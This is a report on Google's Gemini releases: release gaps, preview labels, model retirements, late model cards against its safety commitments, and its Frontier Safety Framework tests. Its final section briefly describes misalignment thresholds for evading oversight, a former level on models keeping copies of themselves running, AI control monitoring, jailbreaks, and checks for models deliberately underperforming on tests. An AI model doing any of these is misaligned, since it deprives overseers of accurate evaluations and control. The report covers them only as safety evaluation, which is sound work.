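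A short gap can also mean a small improvement. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1 and scored three points more on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. Gemini 3 Pro came 238 days after 2.5 Pro and scored 13 points more. Customers may prefer one large improvement to several small ones, since they have to test their software again with each new version. The drawback of Google's approach is that a flagship has to stay competitive for longer, which 3.1 Pro failed to do.

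### Counting Flash or finished models instead

Counting Flash models cuts the longest wait in 2026 from 236 days to 89, the time between 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. After that, Google released a new general model at least every nine weeks or so. Counting Flash shortens the 2025 gap much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out 23 days after 2.5 Pro, and the next generation came 215 days after 2.5 Flash, though Google released revised versions of both models in between.

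In the year after the Gemini 3 Pro launch, Google released another 12 general models, including Flash and Flash-Lite. Anthropic released 13, including its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku lines. Google was therefore slow to release its top models but released models about as often as Anthropic overall. The Anthropic count is based on the company's *Model deprecations*, where the earliest retirement date for a current model is generally a year after its release.

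Counting only finished flagships makes Google look much slower. It declared 1.5 Pro finished in May 2024, 2.5 Pro 390 days later and Argon 483 days after that. A company that used only finished models had to wait almost 16 months after 2.5 Pro for a new Gemini flagship, though Google released two in preview during that time.

### What a preview label allows

A preview or experimental label lets Google release a model early and keep changing it. One reason Google gave for experimental releases was to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", which is publicity. Google did not promise that an experimental model would ever become stable.

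Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the release stages as Google intended. Google released it as a free experimental model on 25 March 2025, then as a paid preview ten days later, with revised previews in May and June and a stable version on 17 June. Developers got the model 12 weeks before the stable version but had to accept changes during that time. When the May preview came out, Google redirected requests for the March version to it, so a program could start getting answers from a different model without any change to its code.

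The "experimental" and "preview" labels meant less in the Gemini app. In May 2025 Google changed the label on the app's 2.5 models from experimental to preview and told 9to5Google (2025) that these were "just name changes". The app showed no notice when Google actually updated 2.5 Pro earlier that week.

Several models never left this stage. Google scheduled 2.0 Pro for shutdown ten months after announcing it, and withdrew 3 Pro after 111 days. By 3 December 2026, 3.1 Pro had been in preview for 287 days. The labels also affected when Google published safety documents.

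Previews also created a practical problem for businesses. In the first half of 2026, a developer using the stable 2.5 models, which Google planned to retire that June, asked on Google's developer forum what to do when that happened. The newer 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro were both still previews. Google later postponed the retirement, but the developer had to plan for a choice between losing a working model and relying on a preview that Google could withdraw at two weeks' notice.

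Google has released every general Gemini model since 3.5 Flash to the public as a finished product. Argon and Carbon each first went through a 13-day restricted stage, open only to approved organisations. OpenAI similarly began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and opened the model to everyone 13 days later. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* attributes that preview to the US government's safety concerns. Argon went through voluntary government testing, so similar procedures may explain the identical delays.

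### Did Google time its launches against rivals?

In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one on each day. Google announced Argon on 30 September, a day after the release date that endoflife.date gives for GPT-6.1 Sol. It opened Carbon to the public a day after Fable 5.2 came out, and released Neon a day after GPT-6.2 Astra.

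Google may have timed its releases that autumn to fall close to its rivals', but chance could also explain the overlap. From September to November, OpenAI and Anthropic released general models on at least nine days. Those days and the ones next to them cover 20 of the period's 65 weekdays. Google announced or opened general models on seven dates, and four were within a day of a rival's release. If Google had picked weekdays at random, it would have got about two such matches on average, and four or more about 14% of the time.

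A routine waiting period is a simpler explanation for the date Google opened Carbon than a response to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Google announced Carbon 12 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, then waited exactly as long to open it as it had with Argon.

The best evidence that a rival's launch affected a company's plans is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's "code red" memo about Gemini 3. OpenAI could not have developed the model in ten days, but it may have brought the release forward. The timing of GPT-4o is more ambiguous. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had published the conference date in advance, so OpenAI could have chosen its own date to draw attention away, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

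### How long a finished model lasts

Google used to keep stable models available for at least a year. Google Cloud lists a lifespan of exactly one year for each stable version of 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, and the next two generations lasted longer. In autumn 2026, Google began replacing some models within months.

| Model | Finished version released | Retired or replaced | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
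| 1.5 Pro, first stable version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 365 days |
| 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 days |
| 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 days |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 days |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 days |
| 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (planned) | 63 days |

3.7 Flash, a finished release, lasted half as long as 3 Pro, which was only a preview. Google had advertised an introductory price for 3.7 Flash that would run until the end of December, but it replaced the model in early October. The later dates apply to the Gemini API, and Google Cloud customers may have a different schedule.

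Rivals give developers more time before shutting down models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in its API after 491 days. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a round of shutdowns spread over three to six months. Google gave 29 days' notice for 2.5 Pro and 14 for Argon. For 3.7 Flash, Google announced the replacement in its release notes on the day it took effect. However, OpenAI ended API access to the GPT-4.5 preview after less than five months.

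Running old models takes up computers that newer ones need. To maintain capacity, Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models available.

### What retirement costs developers

A company that switches models has to test its software again, even if the new model is better on average. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a business explains that its system makes strict decisions based on the model's output, so even small changes are a serious risk. Price matters too. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, Marián describes a team that chose 2.0 Flash for its low cost and learned just before launching its application that the model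 would be discontinued in two months.

Developers complained when Google withdrew 3 Pro. Google told them in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* to switch by 9 March 2026. One replied that Google had announced the shutdown on 26 February, 11 days ahead, although its policy promised two weeks' notice. Another reported days of "unavailable" errors from 3.1 Pro. Some writers preferred the older model for fiction and humour. Google still shut the model down on the planned date. The forum complaints don't show how many customers had trouble, but Google's own dates confirm the short notice.

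Google now often redirects requests to a newer model instead of letting them fail. This keeps many programs running but can hide a change in behaviour or cost. For example, Argon and Carbon have the same price per token, but according to Releasebot's copy of the notes, Carbon may use more tokens for thinking, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to 3.8 Flash, which no longer accepts some of the old settings, so some programs still need new code.

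Researchers can no longer repeat an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro. Requests sent under its old name still work, but Google redirects them to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

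## Has Google published safety documents when it released each model?

Google has not always published safety documents when it released a model, but its record has improved. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, every new Pro, Flash or Gemini 4 model had a model card by the day it opened to the public. Earlier, Gemini 2.0 Flash went about four months without a card, Gemini 2.5 Pro went 22 days, and Gemini 2.0 Pro never got one. Google explained the 2.5 Pro delay by calling the release experimental. The promises it had made contain no exception for experimental models, but they also set no deadline for publication.

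### What Google promised

In July 2023 Google and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a promise to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The full text, as quoted by SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, commits the companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports should include the results of safety tests, and of tests for dangerous capabilities where a company can responsibly disclose them.

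These promises covered only models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. The models already released at the time included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was a borderline case because it was only about as good as GPT-4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly stronger than all of them.

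Google made further promises in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it agreed to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model at several stages, including "before deploying that model or system" (Commitment I)
- publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
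- be open about how it carries out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society (Commitment VII)
- explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing its models' risks (Commitment VIII).

Only the first has a deadline, and it applies to the assessment rather than to publishing the results.

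In April 2025, Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would come once the 2.5 series was generally available. Under this timetable, the public can use a model for months before the full report comes out.

### What California and the European Union now require

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this information meets these requirements. The state can seek a penalty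 of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for Google.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google does not publish how many operations it used to train its Gemini models, so outsiders cannot be sure which of them the law covers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a safety and security report "before placing a model on the market" and give it to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days later if it immediately provides an interim report.

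The European report goes to a regulator. The code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so SB 53 is more useful to an ordinary reader. Neither text exempts a model because its developer calls it experimental or a preview. Both took effect after the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models beginning in August 2025.

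### The dates, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's public list of model cards shows only the date Google published or last updated each card, so the first version can be older. The list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, but the first version of that card is dated 16 April. A card's first version appeared no later than the listed date, so it was not late if that date matches the model's release date.

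The table counts days from first public access rather than from the announcement. A dash means there is no separate document with a known date.

| Model | First public access | First model card | Fuller technical or risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 6 Dec 2023 | undated | 6 Dec 2023 (same day) |
| 1.0 Ultra | 8 Feb 2024 | undated | 6 Dec 2023 (64 days before) |
| 1.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2024 | undated | 15 Feb 2024 (54 days before) |
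| 2.0 Pro | 6 Dec 2024 | never | – |
| 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | by 15 Apr 2025 (up to 125 days after) | 17 Jun 2025 (188 days after) |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 (22 days after) | 17 Jun 2025 (84 days after) |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 (same day) | – |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 (same day) | Nov 2025 (at most 12 days after) |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | by 19 Feb 2026 (no delay) | – |
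| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | by 19 May 2026 (no delay) | – |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | by 2 Sep 2026 (no delay) | – |
| 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | by 13 Oct 2026 (no delay) | Oct 2026 (at most 18 days after) |
| 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | not on the list in early November | – |

For the first two generations of Gemini, Google published a technical report when it announced a model, often before the public could use the model. The Gemini 1.5 Pro report came out almost two months before public access. Google later expanded both reports.

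The order reversed with Gemini 2.0, which Google released before documenting it. That generation had no technical report of its own. Google covered 2.0 Flash in the Gemini 2.5 report, more than six months after 2.0 Flash was released. TechCrunch noted in early April 2025 that 2.0 Flash still had no model card, so the card came 113 to 125 days after the model's release.

The delay in publishing 2.0 Flash's model card attracted less attention than the delay for 2.5 Pro, but it is harder to defend. Google had declared 2.0 Flash finished on 5 February 2025 and was selling it to businesses, so it could not justify the delay by calling the model experimental. Google published the card up to 69 days later.

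### Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22 days without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and paying subscribers of the Gemini app on 25 March 2025, and to people with free accounts a few days later. The launch announcement described the model's reasoning and benchmark results but, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out, did not contain the word "safety". Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta" had published system cards, their name for a longer kind of model card.

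Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch in early April that Google hadn't published a card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, including with testers who tried to make it misbehave. Google was charging for the model within days.

On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said the missing card appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a card a week later, two months before general availability, which was earlier than Doshi had said it would. The criticism may have prompted Google to act, though it had already been preparing to document the model.

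The card was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager". Google told them it was inaccurate to suggest that the company had broken its commitments, and that a technical report would follow.

Google revised the card several times. On 28 April it added that outside testers had examined the model, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In the first version, Google had promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By the version of 9 May, it had replaced that sentence with a general remark that cards may change.

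The technical report appeared on 17 June, the day 2.5 Pro became generally available and about when Google had predicted in the April card. It gave the results of the dangerous-capability tests in much more detail than the card. In the 84 days before the report, anyone deciding whether to build on Google's best model had at most that short card to go by.

### Did "experimental" excuse the delay?

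Part of Google's explanation was that it had tested the model. Testing before release satisfies the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, but Google had separately promised to report publicly, and private testing doesn't meet that promise. Readers can't judge the quality of the tests without seeing the results.

Labelling a model "experimental" also does little to exempt it from the commitments, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions experimental models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both "significant" and "public", although Google could argue that an experimental release does not meet one of those conditions. Google called the model its most advanced, and anyone with an internet connection could soon use it free of charge.

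A card for a model that changes every few weeks soon goes out of date, which is a practical reason to wait. But Google updated this card at least three times in ten weeks, so revising it was evidently not too hard. OpenAI published system cards for unfinished models on the day it released them, for o1-preview in September 2024 and for GPT-4.5, which it called a research preview, in February 2025.

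A better argument for Google, which it did not use much in public, is that the promises contain no deadline. The White House text commits companies to publish reports "for" all significant releases, but does not say when. On that reading, a card published after 22 days keeps the promise. The wording makes this reading hard to refute, but it would also excuse a card published after two years. A report meant to help people use a model safely loses most of its value if it comes after they have started to rely on the model. The delay therefore went against the purpose of the commitments more clearly than it went against their wording.

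Google never published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, on the grounds that the model was only ever experimental. Its promises contain no exception for experimental models, and the lack of a deadline doesn't excuse never publishing a card. The promises cover only "significant" releases, but it is hard to argue that a flagship model wasn't one. 2.0 Pro is a clearer breach than the more famous model that critics chose.

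### The letter from British parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis. TIME reported that 60 members of the UK parliament from several parties had signed it, including former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the campaign's own page, now lists 63. The signatories argued that releasing 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they asked the company to clarify what it understood by deployment and how it cooperated with government testers, and to commit to a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations.

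PauseAI made two separate accusations in its background document. It wrote that Google had violated the *spirit* of Commitment I, on assessing risks, because the first report came almost a month late and did not mention outside testing. The delay was 22 days. Commitment I is a weak basis for the complaint because it covers when a company assesses a model, not when it publishes a report, and calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

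The second accusation was that Google had explicitly violated Commitment VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part in the tests, even when reporters asked. This accusation is stronger than the first because disclosing this is part of the commitment, and the cards and reports that Google published between April and June neither did so nor named the outside testers. A company may have good reasons to keep a tester's identity secret, but it can still state whether any government was involved.

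Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It told Fortune (2025) that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that 2.5 Pro was no exception. This answered the question about governments five months after the release. But the statement was misleading about the timing, because Google confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

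Google had not promised to give the British institute early access to every model. The Seoul text mentions testing by a company's home government, which for Google is the American one, and only where appropriate. The date of a government test matters in such documents because a test before release can delay or stop a launch, while a later one can only lead to corrections.

### What changed with Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

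Google's practice first showed signs of improving before the letter. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August 2025, the day subscribers got the mode. The card for 2.5 Computer Use, a preview for developers, also appeared on the day of release, in October 2025.

Google posted the model card for Gemini 3 Pro some hours before the launch on 18 November and then took it down, but readers had already made copies. Google wrote in the final card that it contained more essential information than earlier ones, particularly about training data and intended uses. That month, Google also published a separate report assessing the model against the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

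Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were both previews, so under the rule Doshi had described, neither needed a model card until it was finished. 3 Pro never left preview, so under that rule it would have had no card for as long as it was available, like 2.0 Pro. Google had clearly given up the rule, since 3 Pro did have a card.

It is hard to say why. SB 53 did not apply until January 2026, although California's governor had signed it seven weeks before the Gemini 3 launch. The EU's duties began the day after the Deep Think card appeared, so Google would have been preparing documents for regulators anyway. The public criticism probably mattered too. It had started in March, long before the letter, and a company can easily avoid a repeat by having the card ready.

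Some gaps remained:

- Google DeepMind's list has no separate card for the Gemini 3 versions of Deep Think from December 2025 and February 2026. Google may regard the Pro cards as covering the mode.
- Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) no longer repeats the promise of a detailed technical report for each model family. Risk reports have partly taken its place, but they serve a different purpose and need not explain how Google built the model.
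- The cards for Gemini 4 raise the question of when a release begins.

The last gap matters because selected cybersecurity defenders got Argon before the public did (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). They got it through Google's Fairwind Program. The model opened to everyone on 13 October. That day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

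Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the 2025 card. It covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It has a section on independent outside testing for each of the misuse risks and for manipulation, whereas Google had said very little about outside testing of 2.5 Pro. But the report is dated October 2026, so it was not yet public when the first defenders started using Argon on 30 September.

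Whether that is a problem under SB 53 depends on the meaning of "deploy". Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank or power company that uses Argon to find flaws in its own software is using the model, which suggests deployment. But Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, quotes Google as wanting to gather feedback and improve its guardrails during Carbon's restricted stage, which sounds more like evaluation. If Argon's release did count as deployment, Google needed a transparency report for it by 30 September. The card is dated 13 October, but that may be the date of an update, and an earlier version could have met the requirement.

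Approved defenders had Carbon from 28 October, but Google DeepMind's list still had no card for it when the company updated another entry on 5 November. That version of the list also lacks Hydrogen and Neon, so it probably dates from before their release on 12 and 18 November. It therefore doesn't show whether Carbon had a card by its public release on 10 November.

Releasing a model to a few vetted organisations shortly before publishing its model card is much less serious than releasing it to the whole public three weeks before. These organisations can ask Google for information directly and may receive documents that others do not. But the public has an interest too, because a model good enough at hacking to need a restricted release can affect people who never use it.

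### OpenAI and Anthropic by the same measure

Google's rivals did not all have a clean record, as the next table shows.

| Release | First public access | Model or system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 14 Mar 2023 | none |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 Aug 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | none |
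| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | never | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 24 Feb 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | none |

OpenAI's record resembles Google's more than the criticism in spring 2025 suggested. After releasing GPT-4o, its flagship, OpenAI took almost four times as long to publish a system card as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its deep research agent, it took a day longer than Google did for 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also decided that GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model. That is a better reason than Google's "experimental" label, since OpenAI already sold more capable models, but both companies decided for themselves when their promises applied.

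Anthropic was the most reliable of the three. It published a card or an addendum to an earlier card on the day it released each new flagship from Claude 3 in March 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Model cards published on time can still differ greatly in what they contain. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of such documents, proposes that a reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lets readers trace part of this. It has a section on how the company decided to release the models, and it names the level of protection Anthropic chose for each one based on the tests.

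By that summer Google was also publishing more detail about its safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that Google's reporting on cyberattack tests was highly detailed and included numerical results and a test suite that others could download. It found only minimal details and no numerical results in Meta's model card.

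## What do Google's safety tests of Gemini measure, and what have they found?

Google tests Gemini for a few abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets critical levels for these abilities and alert thresholds below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that none reached a critical level. Google makes these judgements itself and has not quantified terms such as "severe".

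### The levels now in force

Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2026. The framework has five critical capability levels. To set each one, Google works out how a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need to do so.

| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it | Recommended security level |
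|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on that scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm on that scale | 2+ |
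| AI research, acceleration | has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research, automation | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels are meant to protect the model's parameters from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. They follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

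Google gave misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, a "tracked" level rather than a critical level of its own. Tracked levels are a new category for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the misalignment level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. A second tracked level covers weapons.

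### From an alert to a release decision

Google normally goes through these steps before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company:

1. It runs early-warning tests, giving the model tools and extra computing power to bring out abilities that a determined user could find.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold. Google sets this a little below the critical level, so that the alert comes before a later version gets there.
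3. If the model crosses the threshold, Google estimates how far it is from the critical level and makes a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the critical level is still distant, Google may simply move the threshold.
4. If the model reaches the critical level, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.
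5. An internal governance body decides whether to accept that risk.

The safeguards can include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts and checking who users are. For AI research and misalignment, the approval also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, which is important because AI writes most of the lab's code.

Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A model that reached that level but had safeguards Google considered adequate would not meet these conditions.

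### What changed after 2024

The framework now covers more kinds of harm but contains fewer fixed commitments. Google's original *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set capability levels for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added manipulation.

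Two of the original levels have no direct successor. One described a model that could rent computers and keep copies of itself running on them. The other described a model that could help an expert with a doctorate develop a new biological threat. The current weapons level covers only help to people with low to medium resources, so it would not clearly apply to a model that mainly helped experts.

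Google also changed what counts as a danger in AI research. In 2024, a model reached the first level if it *could* significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Google has since dropped that figure, and a model now reaches the level only after progress has sped up. An actual speed-up is easier to measure than a potential one, but any warning beforehand has to come from the alert threshold.

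Google has also loosened its testing schedule. It originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better methods and data) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It now tests before a new model's first release and decides case by case whether a later version has improved enough to need another full assessment.

In 2024 Google wrote that if a model reached the threshold in early-warning tests before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections. Under the current policy, release, and in some cases further development, depends on whether Google finds the risk acceptable. This may change little in practice, since the old policy also allowed alternatives to a pause.

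### How a cyber test works

Many of Google's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Each has a piece of text, the flag, hidden on a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and read it. A typical challenge goes like this:

1. The model receives a goal, a command line and the address of the target.
2. It scans the target to find out which programs are running.
3. It looks for a weakness, such as an outdated program or a password left in a file.
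4. It writes or adapts code that exploits the weakness and gets in, often with an ordinary user's rights.
5. If necessary, it finds a way to gain an administrator's rights, then reads the flag.

A program checks the flag, so nobody has to judge the answer. For Gemini 2.5, the Gemini Team counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of several attempts, between five and 30 depending on the challenge. This suits a test of danger because an attacker can try again. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and a 96% chance in 30.

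Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about half of the hard challenges in one of Google's sets, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, which left little room to measure further progress. On a newer and harder set, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 from start to finish, so that set was still too hard to show any progress. Even if those 13 challenges are a fair sample, a model that solves none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%.

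The score alone doesn't show whether a model has reached the critical level. A simulated target may have no staff watching for intruders, so the test can make an attack look easier than it would be. But a skilled criminal working with the model might succeed where the model alone fails. Google therefore has to estimate how much the model would help real attackers, and that estimate is much less exact than a count of flags.

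### Results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

In June 2025 the Gemini Team reported that 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached any critical level. The team thought a revised model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind researchers also argued that 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. They said this would require both stealth and situational awareness at the level of the best humans, and that 2.5 Pro had neither. Such an argument holds only while models keep failing the tests, and it assumes that the tests bring out the model's full ability.

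In August 2025, Google found that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to cross that alert threshold, though not to reach the critical level, and took precautions against misuse. Longer reasoning plausibly matters here, because planning a weapon involves many connected technical problems.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro again crossed only the cyber alert threshold, as did 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Google wrote in the model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that the model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required" and that it was keeping its cyber safeguards.

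Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more on AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, it averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a training program's running time from 300 seconds to 47 seconds, while the human solution took 94 seconds. Google still placed it below the critical levels. Beating an expert on a self-contained task is much easier than replacing a research team, which also has to choose problems and decide which results to trust.

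For Gemini 4 Argon, Google supplemented such tests with evidence from its own laboratory. Google found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research, which puts Argon below the acceleration level by the framework's definition. Given Kavukcuoglu's later statement about AI's contribution, this assessment is worth repeating for each new model.

Google trains Argon to behave safely, intervenes while it is running, monitors its use after release and acts against accounts that misuse it. It also uses "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in case its training has not made it trustworthy. Google tested whether the safeguards against misuse covered dangerous requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them.

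In the part on weapons, Google also examined whether Argon recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. Such behaviour could undermine every result in this section, since a model that hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it.

### What outside testers have done

Google has begun giving outside testers earlier access to its models. The UK AI Security Institute had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it got early access to Gemini 3. They wrote that Google had also obtained independent assessments from firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

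Google's report on Argon has sections on outside testing for misuse and manipulation, but none on outside testing for the loss-of-control capability levels. Outside testing would be especially useful for those levels, because Google assesses them partly from its own experience of how fast its research is going.

Britain's AI Security Institute probably could not run its riskiest cyber tests on Argon before Google gave the model to its first customers, approved defenders, on 30 September 2026. The institute had paused those tests after an incident it reported in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that most testing could resume that week.

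The AI Security Institute has not yet reported a Gemini result on its hardest cyber test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the target as a simulated network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke in on every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute expects to test other companies' models later. In Google's own comparison, Argon matched GPT-6 Astra at repairing known security flaws, but that is a different task from finding a route through a whole network.

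The AI Security Institute has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. Joint research may improve the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to each model before release.

### Why cyber defenders got Argon first

Google first released Argon through its Fairwind Program, which gives approved cybersecurity defenders access to models before their public release. A model that helps defenders find flaws to repair can also help attackers find flaws to exploit, so early access is meant to let defenders repair some flaws before attackers have the model.

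Defenders had exclusive access to Argon for 13 days. That is enough time to scan important software and fix urgent problems, but many organisations take longer than that to install a fix once it is written. The program also depends on choosing organisations carefully, since an attacker who gained access through an approved one would get the same head start.

The restricted release doesn't show that Argon had reached the critical cyber level, because Google can restrict a model as a precaution. It also allows small, low-risk releases to trusted testers without a full assessment, provided the governance body accepts the risk.

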